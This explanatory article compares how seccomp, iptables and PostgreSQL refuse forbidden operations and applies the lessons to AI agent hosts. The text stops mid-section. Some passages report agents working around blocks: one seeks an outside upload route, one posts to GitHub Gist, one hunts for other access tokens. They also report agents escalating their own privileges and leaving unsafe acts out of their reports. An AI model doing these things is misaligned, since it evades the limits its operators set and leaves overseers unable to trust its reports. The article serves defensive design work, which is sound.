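# How operating systems, firewalls and databases refuse forbidden operations, and what carries over to AI agents

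## What does a system decide when it refuses an operation?

Access control governs which operations a program or user may carry out. An operating system limits the files a program can open, a firewall limits the traffic that crosses a network boundary, and a database limits the tables a user can read. Each has an *enforcement point*, a component that checks an operation before it runs and can stop it. A *denial*, or refusal, is the enforcement point's decision not to carry out a requested operation because a policy forbids it. Designers must also decide what happens to the program that made the request, and over the decades they have made quite different choices. The same problem now arises with AI *agents*, language models that pursue a task by repeatedly choosing actions and reading the results.

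On Linux, only the kernel, the core of the operating system, can open a file or a network connection. A program requests such operations by making a *system call*. A process can have a *seccomp filter*, a small program that determines what the kernel does with each system call the process makes. According to the Linux manual's *seccomp(2)*, the filter checks the call's number and arguments and returns an action, such as killing the process or giving it an error number.

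A firewall does the same job for packets, the small units in which data crosses a network. Void Linux's *iptables/ip6tables* manual page describes a long-used Linux tool in which each rule pairs criteria with a target. If a packet doesn't match a rule, the tool checks it against the next one, and if it matches a rule whose target is DROP, the tool discards it.

The chapter *Row Security Policies* in PostgreSQL's manual has a worked example of a refused query. A user named Alice may read most columns of a table of accounts, but not the column of password hashes. When Alice asks for the whole table, the database returns "permission denied for table passwd" and no rows.

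Agents act through *tool calls*, which are structured requests to do things such as run a command or send an email. *Sapien* (2026) describes an enforcement point that generates a policy from the user's request and checks every proposed call against that policy before the call runs. When it refuses a call, it returns a message that identifies the argument at fault.

### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, so something else has to turn its requests into actions. That is the job of the *agent host*, the program that runs the model, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts the division of labour flatly: "The model never runs anything on its own." The loop goes like this:

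1. The host sends the model the user's request, together with a description of each available tool.
2. The model replies with a final answer or with a tool call, which names a tool and supplies its arguments.
3. If the reply is a tool call, the host runs it or refuses it.
4. The host sends back a *tool result*, the text it returns in answer to the call, and the model replies again as in step 2.

The loop normally ends when the model produces an answer with no tool call in it.

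In step 4, the host of OpenAI's coding agent Codex appends the result to the existing prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model, so each prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). A refusal therefore stays in the prompt for every later choice in the run, at least until the conversation grows too long and the host replaces it with a shorter version. In an ordinary program, by contrast, the error number is stored in a variable that the next failing call overwrites.

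Step 3 is the obvious place for an enforcement point, but a check there covers only calls that pass through the host. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search, on its own servers, and a search has usually finished before the developer's program sees any trace of it. Codex's sandbox applies to its own shell tool, and Bolin notes that tools from outside servers have to supply their own guardrails. A rule such as "send data only to internal addresses" works only to the extent that it covers the channels by which data can leave.

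### An agent with a report to deliver

Suppose a company has an agent prepare its monthly report. The agent may write files only in its own workspace and send data only to internal addresses. It reads the sales figures, writes the report, and calls an upload tool to put the file on the company's document server. The upload times out. This is a *fault*, a failure with a technical cause; no policy blocked the upload. The agent still has to deliver the report, so it proposes uploading the file to an outside file-sharing site and sending the manager a link. The enforcement point in the host checks the destination, finds that it is not internal, and refuses the upload.

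The story is invented, but agents do similar things. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a feature in which a second model approves or blocks the actions of Anthropic's coding agent. It gives examples adapted from an internal log of incidents. In one, an agent set out to share a script for debugging and wrote a command that would have posted it to GitHub Gist, an outside service for sharing text snippets. In another, an agent hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens it could use.

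### Five decisions in one refusal

Refusing the upload only stops the file from going to the outside site. The host's designer still has to decide whether to let the agent keep running, whether to tell it about the refusal, whether to give it a reason, whether to notify anyone else or give them a say, and what to do with the work already done.

One decision is whether to end the run. If the host ends it immediately, neither the outside site nor the manager gets the report, and the agent can't retry the internal server a minute later. If the host lets the run continue, the agent can retry the server, but it can also look for another way to send the report outside.

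A system can prevent an operation without telling the user that it did. When Alice tries to change the administrator's real name in PostgreSQL, the row policy prevents it, and the database returns "UPDATE 0", meaning that the command succeeded and changed no rows. Alice would get the same reply if no such row existed. The PostgreSQL manual warns that this silence could be disastrous during a backup, because the copy would lack rows and nobody would know. Its remedy is a setting that makes the database raise an error whenever a policy would have filtered the results. The forbidden rows remain inaccessible, but the user learns of the restriction. For the monthly report, a silent refusal would mean that the upload tool returns an empty result. The model could not determine from that result whether the file had arrived, and it might well tell the manager that it had.

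A caller can also get notice without a reason, or with a misleading one. The Linux firewall's REJECT target discards a packet, as DROP does, but also returns an error packet to the sender. According to the manual page from Netfilter, which develops the firewall, the default error is "port unreachable", which a sender also gets when no program is listening on the port. An administrator who doesn't mind the sender knowing that a policy blocked the packet can choose "admin-prohibited" instead. An agent can receive a much fuller explanation than an error code. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes an enforcement point that blocks an email and returns a message that the action would have leaked sensitive data under the influence of untrusted input, and that the agent should not send email to external addresses.

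Other parties may learn of a refusal afterwards or make the decision themselves. When the kernel kills a process, the parent process can read the cause from its child's exit status, and a system can also record a refusal in an audit log. To let another party decide, Linux can hold a system call while a supervising process chooses what to do with it, and an agent host can similarly ask a person. In the example, the manager might know that the file-sharing site belongs to the company's auditors and approve the upload.

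A system that refuses an operation also decides what happens to the work done before it. A database groups changes into *transactions*, which take effect entirely or not at all, and when it *aborts* a transaction it undoes every change the transaction had made. Few other enforcement points can undo earlier work in this way. If the host kills the reporting agent, for example, that doesn't remove the draft from the workspace or recall any email the agent has already sent.

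The table compares seven established responses on these five decisions. Four are seccomp filter actions (kill, error code, supervisor decision and log-only), two are firewall responses (silent drop and open reject), and one is a database response (abort).

| Response | Does the caller keep running? | Does it get notice? | Does it get a reason? | Does anyone else get notice or decide? | Does it undo earlier work? |
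|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill | No | No, it ends at once | No | Parent process sees the cause of death; audit log, if enabled | No |
| Error code | Yes | Yes | A number that the filter's author picks | Audit log, if enabled | No |
| Silent drop | Yes, often waiting for a reply | No | No | Firewall log, if enabled | No |
| Open reject | Yes | Yes | A short code, which may hide the policy | Firewall log, if enabled | No |
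| Supervisor decision | Yes, after a pause | As the supervisor chooses | As the supervisor chooses | Yes, the supervisor decides | No |
| Log-only | Yes, and the operation runs | No | No | Log | No |
| Abort | Yes, but the transaction is over | Yes | Error code and message | Server log, if enabled | Yes, all of the transaction's changes |

Unlike the other entries in the table, log-only refuses nothing. The table includes it because administrators use it to find out what a policy would block before they enforce it.

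An enforcement point can change how it responds to forbidden operations during a run. In Claude Code's auto mode, a blocked action comes back to the agent as a tool result with an instruction to find a safer path, and the run continues. After three denials in a row, or twenty in total, the host stops the model and asks a person. If there is no person to ask, it ends the process.

### A program and a model as the refused party

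All the older responses in the table were developed for callers whose behaviour somebody had programmed in advance. The Linux manual demonstrates this with a filter that refuses the system call for starting another program and returns error number 99, which stands for "Cannot assign requested address", an unrelated networking error. The refused program looks up the number, prints that message and exits, and it would do the same on every run. In a second demonstration, the filter refuses the call for writing output. The command `whoami`, which normally prints the user's name, then starts but prints nothing, not even an error message, because that would need the same call.

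Better programs do more than print the error, but they still choose among branches a programmer has prepared. The five-character error code is enough to pick a branch, so PostgreSQL's manual advises applications to test the code rather than the wording of the message, which may change with a new release or a translation. According to Yugabyte's *Transaction error codes in YSQL*, which documents a database with the same style of codes, a client can retry after a deadlock (two transactions each waiting for the other), but retrying after "insufficient privilege" will probably achieve nothing until somebody grants the privilege.

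A language model has no such branches. It reads the refusal as part of a long text and composes a next step, so it also acts on the wording that PostgreSQL's manual tells programmers to ignore. The author of a conventional program could state exactly how many times it retries, but Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* gives only a range for Claude, which will retry an invalid request "2–3 times" with corrections before apologising to the user.

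Models also respond differently to the same message. In *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026), a search tool was changed to return a brief notice that it had found nothing reliable, instead of irrelevant passages, whenever its index held no answer. Two Qwen3 models declined to answer 23% of these questions before the change and 97% after it. The rates for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 changed by about two percentage points. They mostly answered from memory and were right on 39% of these questions, so ignoring the notice was not always a mistake. Search-R1, a smaller model trained to search, almost never declined, and in 72% of its wrong answers its reasoning included a finding that no search had returned. The notice concerned missing information rather than a forbidden act, so these figures do not carry over directly to policy denials.

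The host also matters. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) asked agents to summarise a file they lacked permission to read, on a machine where they could grant themselves administrator rights without a password. They tested two hosts, both with GPT-5 as the model, and counted 14 cases of an agent raising its own privileges in 18 runs under Magentic-One and one case in 18 runs under the HAL Generalist Agent.

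That scenario was one of seven, and most of the others were ordinary faults such as a missing file or a dead link. Across all seven, 1,297 of 2,000 runs included at least one unsafe act of medium or high severity, such as probing unrelated systems or working around an access restriction. Under the same grading, one of 406 successful runs without errors did. The agents left about half of these acts out of their final reports to the user. If somebody needs to know about a refused upload, or about what the agent tried next, the host therefore has to send that notice itself.

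## What can Linux do with a forbidden system call?

Linux has more than 300 system calls, and most programs leave a large part of them unused. The unused calls are still a security risk, because each one runs kernel code that may contain a bug, and an attacker who takes over a program can make any call the program could. Seccomp, short for "secure computing", lets a process give up the calls it doesn't need.

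Andrea Arcangeli added seccomp to Linux in March 2005, according to *Pledge*, a page on isopenbsdsecu.re, a website about OpenBSD's security features. The original version, now called strict mode, allowed a process only four calls: read, write, exit and return from a signal handler. If the process made any other call, the kernel killed it. Strict mode suited programs that only computed, perhaps on untrusted code read from a pipe, but hardly any others. In 2012, Linux 3.5 added filters, which let a program's author choose which calls to permit and how the kernel responds to the rest. Kees Cook (2026), who maintains seccomp, describes strict mode as "kinda deprecated" and wants nothing new to use it.

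### Installing a filter

Authors write filters in the instruction language of the Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF), which dates from the early 1990s and originally served to select network packets. A filter can have up to 4,096 instructions, and many developers use a library to generate them. Installation takes three steps:

1. The process sets a flag called `no_new_privs`, which stops it from gaining privileges by starting another program. A process that already has administrator privileges can skip this step.
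2. It passes the filter to the kernel with the `seccomp` system call.
3. The kernel checks that the filter is valid and attaches it to the calling thread. From then on, the kernel runs the filter before it carries out any system call from that thread.

The flag in the first step prevents an attack that the Linux manual describes. Some programs start with administrator privileges no matter who launches them, then give those privileges up by calling `setuid`. Without the flag, an ordinary user could install a filter that skips `setuid` and returns 0, the value for success, and then launch such a program. The program would keep its administrator privileges while doing things its author considered safe only for an ordinary user, so blocking a call but reporting success can be more dangerous than allowing it.

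Child processes inherit the filter, and it stays in force when a process replaces itself with another program. A process can add more filters if the existing ones allow the system call that adds them, but it can't remove or loosen any. If it could, an attacker who had taken over the process could do the same.

Because a filter is permanent, one loaded at startup has to allow every call the server will need, including any it may need only while starting, for as long as the server runs. Rossi, Abbadini and colleagues (2026) note in *SysComb* that most production applications load one overly permissive filter at startup and rarely change it afterwards. SysComb works around this with small programs inside the kernel that detect which phase an application has reached and switch the set of permitted calls. In its strictest setting, a later phase can regain calls that an earlier one lacked, which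 ordinary seccomp never allows.

### What a filter can check

For each call, the filter receives the call's number, a code for the processor architecture, the address of the instruction that made the call, and up to six arguments as raw 64-bit values.

A system call's number depends on the architecture. On 64-bit Intel and AMD machines, the call for starting another program is number 59, but a program there can also use the older 32-bit convention, in which that call is number 11. A filter that blocks 59 without checking the architecture code can therefore miss the 32-bit call. *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, in the Linux kernel documentation, calls this the biggest pitfall in writing filters. The manual also recommends listing the permitted calls instead of the forbidden ones, because a list of forbidden calls needs updating whenever the kernel gains a dangerous call.

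Checking a system call's arguments has a more serious limit. When a program opens a file, it passes the kernel a pointer, the address in memory where the file's name is stored, and a BPF filter can't follow pointers. The filter can block all file opening, or allow opening only for reading, but it can't distinguish one file from another. So a seccomp filter couldn't enforce the rule that the reporting agent may write only in its own workspace.

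This restriction prevents time-of-check to time-of-use attacks. If a filter relied on the file name, another thread could change the name after the check but before the kernel used it, and the kernel would then open a file that the filter had not approved. The kernel documentation therefore states that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox" and leaves rules about particular files and data flows to other mechanisms.

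### Eight possible responses

The filter returns a 32-bit number. The upper 16 bits specify an action and the lower 16 bits carry data for that action. For example, in the manual's demonstration with error number 99, the filter returns 0x00050063, where 0x0005 is the action for returning an error number and 0x0063 is 99 in hexadecimal. The table lists the actions in order of precedence, with the values from Android's copy of the kernel header file.

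| Action | Value | Since Linux | Does the call run? | What does the program observe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill process | 0x80000000 | 4.14 | No | Nothing, since all its threads end |
| Kill thread | 0x00000000 | 3.5 | No | The calling thread ends and any others continue |
| Trap | 0x00030000 | 3.5 | No | A signal, which it can handle |
| Errno | 0x00050000 | 3.5 | No | A failed call and an error number |
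| User notification | 0x7fc00000 | 5.0 | If the supervisor allows it | A pause, then a result |
| Trace | 0x7ff00000 | 3.5 | If the tracer allows it | A pause, then a result |
| Log | 0x7ffc0000 | 4.14 | Yes | The normal result |
| Allow | 0x7fff0000 | 3.5 | Yes | The normal result |

*Kill process* ends the program as if SIGSYS, the signal for a bad system call, had killed it. A program can normally install a handler, a function that runs when a signal arrives, but here the kernel ignores the handler. The kernel also tries to save the program's memory to a file, called a core dump, so developers can investigate. Filter authors choose this action when they see a forbidden call as a sign of attack.

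*Kill thread*, the original kill action, ends only the thread that made the call. It already had the lowest available value, zero, when Cook (2017), in *[PATCH v4 3/4] seccomp*, added an action that had to rank below it. Cook gave the new action the value 0x80000000 and had the kernel read the values as signed integers, which makes that value negative.

*Trap* sends the same signal but lets the program's handler run. The handler receives the call's number, the architecture and the address of the instruction. It can write a report and exit, or do the work in a permitted way and put a result where the program expects the kernel's return value. Web browsers use *trap* for both purposes.

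*Errno* makes the call fail with the error number the filter put in the data half. Container runtimes, which run packaged applications in isolation from each other, rely heavily on this action. The error number affects a good deal of what the program does next.

With *user notification*, the kernel pauses the call while a supervising process determines how to handle it. Container managers use this for operations such as attaching a file system, which they may carry out for the container.

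*Trace* is an older way of involving another process, the tracer, through the interface that debuggers use. The tracer can let the call go ahead, replace it with a different call, or skip it and supply an invented result. Before Linux 4.8, the kernel didn't run the filter again after the tracer acted, so a process allowed to trace another could escape the filter. Docker's standard filter therefore blocked tracing on those kernels.

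With both user notification and trace, the kernel doesn't run the call if the deciding process is missing, perhaps because it has crashed. It returns ENOSYS, the error number for "this system call does not exist here".

*Log* runs the call after recording it, and *allow* simply runs it.

### When two filters disagree

A process can have several filters, such as one from a container runtime and another the application installed itself. For every call, the kernel runs all of them and applies the returned action with the lowest value, which is the least permissive. A new filter therefore can't permit a call that an older one refuses with an error.

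This rule can prevent a supervisor from being notified of a call it is meant to decide on. Suppose a container manager installs a filter that returns user notification for `mount`, so that a supervisor can decide on every attempt to attach a file system. The container also has a general-purpose filter that answers `mount` with EPERM ("operation not permitted", error number 1). When a program in the container calls `mount`, the first filter returns 0x7fc00000 and the second returns 0x00050001. Errno has the lower action value, so the program receives EPERM and the supervisor receives no notification.

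Installing the filters in the opposite order would make no difference. To let the supervisor decide on `mount` calls, the manager has to change the general-purpose filter so that it allows `mount`. Nothing reports the conflict, and the supervisor gets no sign that a program tried the call. If two filters both return errno with different numbers, their actions tie and the program gets the number from the newer filter.

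A filter may also return an action the kernel doesn't recognise, most likely because the filter's author wrote it for a newer kernel. The kernel can't determine whether that action would have allowed the call or blocked it. If it ran the call anyway, a policy that used a new kind of refusal would offer no protection on older kernels. So it applies the harshest response. Up to Linux 4.13 that meant killing the thread, and Cook's companion patch, *[PATCH v4 2/4] seccomp*, changed it to killing the process.

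This protects the policy but can harm the program. Linux 4.14, which doesn't have user notification, kills a program when a filter returns that action, even if the supervisor might have approved the call. Linux 4.13 ends a thread when a filter returns the log action, even though that action isn't meant to interfere with the program. Since version 4.14, a program can check which actions the kernel supports before installing a filter.

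### Should a forbidden call be fatal?

If the author has listed every call a program needs and the program makes a different one, an attacker may be running code inside it. Killing the process stops that code, while returning an error number lets it keep trying other calls until it finds a permitted one that does damage.

The case doesn't depend on there being an attacker, however. Theo de Raadt, the founder of the operating system OpenBSD, gave another reason in a December 2017 message, which bsdb0y reproduces in an introduction to OpenBSD's own version of seccomp. He wrote that "libraries and programs are full of unchecked system calls", meaning that the code never tests whether the calls worked. A program that continues after such a failure is in a state nobody planned for, and is easier to exploit. The `setuid` attack shows what can happen when a program continues without having given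 up its privileges.

A kill is also easier to notice, because the kernel records it in the audit log by default. It records an errno refusal only if the filter was installed with logging turned on or an administrator has chosen to audit the process.

A complete list of permitted calls is hard to write, however. *The Linux Sandbox* describes how Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, confines its processes. It points out that the list must cover every call the code could make, including calls made by other people's code. Those calls can change when a library is updated. For years, the standard C library on Linux opened files with `open`, but version 2.26 switched to `openat`. A filter that permitted only `open` would have broken programs whose own source code hadn't changed.

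Legitimate programs have crashed this way. In *wireguard-go on android crashes due seccomp enforcement of sys_inotify_init* (2018), Demir reported that the Android version of WireGuard, a program for encrypted network connections, began crashing as soon as it connected after a ChromeOS machine was updated to Android 9. The log showed that seccomp had blocked `inotify_init`, a call for watching files for changes. A report to the Go programming language's developers describes test programs that crashed on 64-bit Intel versions of Android when they printed a line of text, apparently because the filter blocked a call named `access`. The same tests ran normally on three other processor architectures.

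Automatic tools help with the list but don't complete it. *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026), a survey of cloud security, covers Confine, which analyses the programs inside a container to find calls it can disable. Confine disabled more than 145 calls across 150 Docker images and neutralised 51 known kernel vulnerabilities. But analysing code without running it works poorly for interpreted languages and for libraries that a program loads while running. Running the program and recording its calls misses whatever the test didn't exercise. *BEACON* (2025), which describes a tool that records calls this way, warns that a policy that is correct in one configuration "can crash or silently degrade" a container in another.

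That warning applies to error numbers too. In one of BEACON's examples, a container fails at startup with the message "Operation not permitted". An error number gives a program the chance to cope with a missed rule, but the program may still fail, and if it copes badly, the problem may go unnoticed for longer than a crash would. The manual adds that testing can miss such bugs if they are in rarely used code.

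The manual warns that killing only one thread is likely to leave the rest of the process permanently inconsistent and possibly corrupt. For example, if the killed thread held a lock on shared data, the other threads may wait for it forever. Cook had received several requests for seccomp to kill the whole process instead, but some programs depended on losing just one thread, so Linux kept the existing action and added a second that kills the whole process.

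### Who kills and who returns an error

Android 8 (Android O) began crashing any app that makes a forbidden system call, with a log line such as "seccomp prevented call to disallowed system call 55". Lawrence (2017), an engineer on Android's security team, describes a single filter attached to the process from which every app starts, so all apps inherit it. The team permitted every call that Android's C library uses, the calls needed to start the system, and those that popular apps made during Google's compatibility tests. This left 17 of 271 calls blocked on 64-bit ARM processors and 70 of 364 on 32-bit ones. Lawrence told affected developers to rework their apps. A later change, which appears in the e Foundation's copy of Android's code, gave apps and the central system process separate filters.

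Chrome uses trap. The handler in Chromium's *sigsys handlers* records the call's number and first four arguments, then deliberately crashes the process by writing to an invalid memory address derived from the call's number, so that the number shows up in the crash report as the address of the fault. For a few calls, the handler runs a harmless equivalent instead. If a thread looks up its own scheduling settings by ID, the handler repeats the call with 0 instead, which means the same thing and which the policy allows. Firefox takes a similar approach. According to Mozilla's wiki, its handler logs the call, starts the crash reporter, tries to record which JavaScript code was running and ends the process, but it can also substitute another action for particular calls.

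Docker, a widely used container runtime, has a default profile that permits a list of calls and returns a permission error for all others. This disables around 44 calls, according to Docker's documentation. The company calls the profile "moderately protective while providing wide application compatibility". The profile changes as new attacks appear. After the vulnerability CVE-2026-31431 was discovered, for instance, it began to refuse network sockets of the type that gives access to the kernel's cryptographic functions.

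OpenBSD has a different mechanism for the same purpose, called *pledge(2)*. De Raadt proposed it in 2015 as a simpler alternative to BPF filters, saying it was "insane" to have to write a program to observe your program. A program uses *pledge* to name the groups of operations it will need from then on, out of about three dozen. After calling `pledge("stdio rpath", NULL)`, for example, a program can work with files it has already opened and open others for reading, but it can't create files or connect to the network. Later calls can only shorten the list. A programmer can place the call after the startup work, so the program doesn't keep permissions it needed only at the beginning.

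If the program breaks its promise, OpenBSD usually kills it with a signal that it can't catch, and the system's accounting records mark the process as killed for a pledge violation. If the programmer includes "error" in the list, forbidden calls instead fail with ENOSYS. De Raadt introduced this option in the message that warned about unchecked system calls, and urged "EXTREME CAUTION" in using it. He meant it to let one program restrict another that it starts, such as a text editor that should have no network access. The editor's author never agreed to that restriction, so an attempted connection, which is normal everywhere else, shouldn't get the editor killed. With "error" set, if the editor itself calls `pledge` and requests more than its parent allowed, the kernel ignores the request and returns success.

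Most of these choices depend on who wrote the policy. The developers of Chrome, Firefox and OpenBSD's own programs wrote both the program and its restrictions, so a crash report reaches people who can correct either one. Docker's profile applies to software that its authors have never seen, and the "error" option addresses the same situation on a smaller scale. Android is the exception, since it crashes other people's apps. It could do this because it blocked only calls that its own C library and the tested apps didn't use. Even so, the WireGuard and Go reports show that some legitimate programs used blocked calls.

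### Logging without refusing

If a filter kills the program on any forbidden call, its developer finds at most one missing rule per run. The log action records the call and lets the program continue, so one run can reveal every missing rule on the paths that the program takes. The kernel documentation recommends it to developers for this purpose. SysComb also has a tracing mode for building its filters. Once the filters are in use, it offers a choice between logging a forbidden call, returning a permission error and killing the program.

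Larger access control systems on Linux can also log forbidden operations without blocking them. SELinux decides what a process may do by comparing labels on processes and files with a central policy. In its *permissive mode*, the kernel checks each operation against the policy, logs the denials it would have issued, and lets the operations proceed. An administrator can switch the whole machine to this mode or only one type of process. AppArmor, which attaches a profile of permitted file paths and other resources to each program, has a *complain mode* that an administrator sets for individual profiles. Its tools can read the log and propose new rules. Even in complain mode, AppArmor still enforces any explicit deny rules in the profile.

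Android's developers have a cruder way to test whether seccomp caused a crash. On test versions of the system, they switch SELinux to permissive mode and restart Android's app environment, which then installs no seccomp filter. The restart is necessary because nobody can remove a filter from a running process.

Log-only mode provides no protection. By the time an administrator reads that a program opened a forbidden file, the program has already read the file. If an attacker is active during the trial, the log will include the attacker's calls along with legitimate ones, and an administrator who turns the log into rules without examining it will permanently allow them all. If an administrator has removed "log" from the kernel's list of recordable actions, seccomp's log action still lets the call run but may not record it.

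The log also misses some calls that a longer trial wouldn't reveal, because it records what a program does when every call succeeds. Some programs try a newer system call first and use an older one only if that fails. The newer call works during the trial, so the older one never appears in the log. If the author then blocks the newer call, the program will try the older one, which the author had no reason from the trial to permit.

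## How do programs react to a "permission denied" error?

When a system call fails, a program has to decide from an error number (*errno*) whether to give up, ask for more rights or try a different call. The table shows the three numbers that matter most when a policy may be involved. The definitions come from *Error Codes*, a chapter in GNU's manual for glibc, the C library of most Linux distributions, and the first two numbers come from Arch Linux's copy of the Linux manual.

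| Name | Number | Message | Meaning | Sensible reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPERM | 1 | Operation not permitted | Only the owner or a process with special privileges can do this | Give up, or try with other rights |
| EACCES | 13 | Permission denied | The file's permissions don't allow the attempt | Give up, or ask the owner to change the permissions |
| ENOSYS | 38 on most processors | Function not implemented | This system has no such call | Use an older call |

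EPERM and EACCES usually depend on who makes the request. An administrator may succeed where an ordinary user failed, but trying a different call won't help the user, because the kernel normally applies the same checks to equivalent calls. Extra rights don't help with ENOSYS. According to the glibc manual, the call will keep failing until somebody installs a newer library or operating system. However, the program can immediately try an older call that may do the same job.

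C libraries rely on that last reaction. Most programs call library functions and leave the choice of system call to the library. When Linux gains an improved call, the library can try it first and fall back to the older one if it gets ENOSYS, so the same program runs on new and old kernels. Weimer (2021), in *RFC*, quotes glibc's code for creating threads, which works like this:

1. Call `clone3`, the newer system call for creating threads and processes.
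2. If it succeeds, or fails with any error except ENOSYS, return that result.
3. If it fails with ENOSYS, call the older `clone` instead.

### How containers broke the fallback

Docker starts containers with runc, a program that follows a specification from the Open Container Initiative, a standards group. Under that specification, a refused system call failed with EPERM by default. Docker's profile lists the calls it permits, so programs also got EPERM for calls added to Linux after the list was written, even if the host's kernel was too old to have them. A library that got EPERM from a new call then reported failure to the program instead of trying the older call, which the profile would have permitted.

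This happened in 2020 with the system call `faccessat2`. Programs use a library function, `faccessat`, to check whether a user may read, write or execute a file. The older system call behind it didn't support all the function's options, so glibc approximated some of the answers itself. With `faccessat2`, the kernel does the whole check. Weimer (2020), in *syscalls*, reported that existing applications that hadn't been recompiled were failing in containers, because the updated glibc now handled their `faccessat` calls with `faccessat2`.

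Mark Wielaard, replying to Weimer, described a similar problem in the debugging tool Valgrind, which tries the newer call `statx` before older ones. He complained of "really obscure errors that are really hard to diagnose". Programs built with recent versions of musl, another C library, also broke, according to *seccomp filter should return ENOSYS for unknown syscalls*, a bug report to runc's developers.

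If glibc worked around this by also falling back when it gets EPERM, it could report that a forbidden file was accessible, which would defeat the purpose of calling `faccessat2`. The error may be a real refusal by a security module such as SELinux, and glibc's approximation doesn't take such modules into account.

Jann Horn, another participant in the thread, pointed out a wider security problem. A newer call may offer a safety option that the older one lacks. If a program can't tell a filter's refusal from a genuine one, it may have to retry with the older call after every EPERM and lose that protection even on systems where the new call works.

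Weimer proposed a way to tell whether an EPERM came from `faccessat2` itself or from a filter that blocks the call. After an EPERM, the library would repeat the call with an argument that is certain to be wrong, such as a null pointer in place of a file name. A working `faccessat2` would return EFAULT, the error for a bad address. A filter that refuses the call by its number would return EPERM again, because it doesn't check the argument. The library could fall back only if the second call also returned EPERM.

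Weimer called this "quite ugly" and wanted the kernel developers' approval before putting it into glibc, but they refused. Christian Brauner objected to making a call several times just to find out whether it was available, and Christoph Hellwig called the idea "completely insane". Both wanted the container specification to change instead. Weimer preferred that too, but he worried about the delay because, if a future security fix required programs to use a new system call, glibc couldn't rely on that call in containers.

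### The repairs, and one that went wrong

In *seccomp*, Aleksa Sarai, a runc developer who posts as cyphar (2021), called the EPERM default "a fairly significant mistake" and wrote a fix, which the project merged on 31 January 2021. The fix adds about ten instructions before the filter that compare the requested call's number with the highest number in the profile. If the call's number is higher, the call gets ENOSYS. Otherwise, the original filter applies. Linux assigns call numbers roughly in order, so a call with a higher number is usually newer than the profile.

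The rule can't detect a new call whose number is below the highest one in the profile. One reviewer asked about a profile that permits `process_madvise`, number 440 on 64-bit Intel and AMD machines, but doesn't mention `faccessat2`, number 439. Sarai confirmed that `faccessat2` would get EPERM and said this was intentional, since an author who lists call 440 has presumably considered call 439 and decided against it.

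By July 2021, that presumption had apparently failed for `clone3`. Users of GitHub Actions and Azure DevOps, two services that build and test software, reported that it failed with EPERM in containers. Weimer thought the likely cause was an update to Docker's profile that had added a rule for `close_range` (number 436) but none for `clone3` (number 435). That moved the boundary past `clone3`, so its error changed from ENOSYS to EPERM. Sarai had also written the profile update, two days before proposing the runc repair, and conceded in the discussion that the scheme seemed "a bit too complicated".

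The new glibc treated EPERM from `clone3` as final, so programs in affected containers couldn't start threads. The effect was severe because nearly every large program uses them. Some users worked around the wrong error number by turning seccomp off for the container, which removed all of its protection.

Gravi and Berrangé (2021), in *seccomp*, added an explicit rule to Docker's 20.10 series that makes `clone3` fail with ENOSYS. Docker couldn't simply allow the call, because its policy depends on the flags a program passes when creating a thread or process. The filter can read those flags in a `clone` call, but `clone3` puts them behind a pointer, which the filter can't follow. ENOSYS makes glibc fall back to `clone`, so the filter can check the flags.

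Berrangé made the same choice in *seccomp* for QEMU, which runs virtual machines. QEMU's filter needs the flags to distinguish a new thread from a new process. Berrangé warns that the change may need revisiting if Linux ever supports a processor architecture that has `clone3` but not `clone`.

The container specification changed too when *seccomp* (Scrivano, 2021) added a setting for the error that a profile returns by default. Profiles that don't use the setting still default to EPERM. *seccomp profile* (Levin, 2021) records that FreeIPA, an identity-management software project, then switched its profile's default to ENOSYS.

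The new setting takes an error number, but ENOSYS is 38 on most processors, 89 on MIPS and 90 on 64-bit SPARC. A profile saved on one machine could therefore return an unrelated error on another. Docker's developers had the same problem with their `clone3` rule and wrote a separate version of it for MIPS.

Old container software also stays in use for years after a repair. Lennert Buytenhek, who maintains an event-handling library, eventually made it treat EPERM as ENOSYS for one call, `epoll_pwait2`. He explained in the discussion of Scrivano's change that he did this partly because some users ran container software on CentOS 7, which no longer received updates, so they couldn't get the repair. The workaround is much safer here than it would be for `faccessat2`, because `epoll_pwait2` only waits for events and its documentation doesn't list a permission error as a possible result.

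### Is "not permitted" the honest answer?

Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, defended EPERM ("not permitted") in Weimer's 2020 thread. He argued that ENOSYS ("not implemented") would be false, because the kernel has the call and the filter forbids it. A developer of systemd, the software that manages services on most Linux systems, made a similar argument in *How to disable seccomp in systemd-nspawn?*, a mailing-list thread about systemd's container tool. The developer considered the tool's filter a form of access control and wanted to "communicate that correctly" to the programs inside, rather than return ENOSYS and pretend that a call was missing.

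Sarai had more practical reasons for keeping EPERM in some cases. Many existing profiles omit a call on purpose and assume that programs will get EPERM. A profile may also permit a call with some arguments and refuse it with others, as Docker does when it lets programs use `clone` to start threads but refuses certain flags. If a refused flag produced ENOSYS, the error would indicate that `clone` didn't exist, even to a program that had just used it successfully. Sarai expected such errors to confuse glibc as well.

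Supporters of ENOSYS replied that it doesn't weaken the policy. In the runc bug report, one wrote that a filter returning ENOSYS for unlisted calls "effectively just emulates an old kernel". The forbidden call still doesn't run, and C libraries are already written to work on old kernels. With EPERM, the library call fails and the user gets an error unrelated to their own permissions.

Another comment in the same report identified the underlying mistake. The profiles returned EPERM both for calls their author had considered and refused and for calls the author had never heard of. A program should usually accept the first kind of refusal, but respond to the second by trying an older call. Because EPERM covered both, glibc gave up on operations that the policy allowed, even though it was following the published meaning of the error. If it had treated every EPERM as a missing call, it would have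 hidden genuine refusals.

The `clone3` rule complicates this division, because Docker now refuses that call deliberately and still returns ENOSYS. This works because the program can do the same job with a permitted call that the filter can check. A filter's author can therefore choose the error based on whether the program should look for another way. If it should, ENOSYS is better, even when the kernel does implement the call. If every equivalent call is also forbidden, EPERM saves the program from trying them and gives the user a better idea of the cause.

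### Errors that programs don't check

An accurate error number doesn't help if the program never checks it. Linux developers ran into this problem with `setuid`. A server that does work for users typically starts a child process, which calls `setuid` to switch to the user's account and then `execve` to start the user's program.

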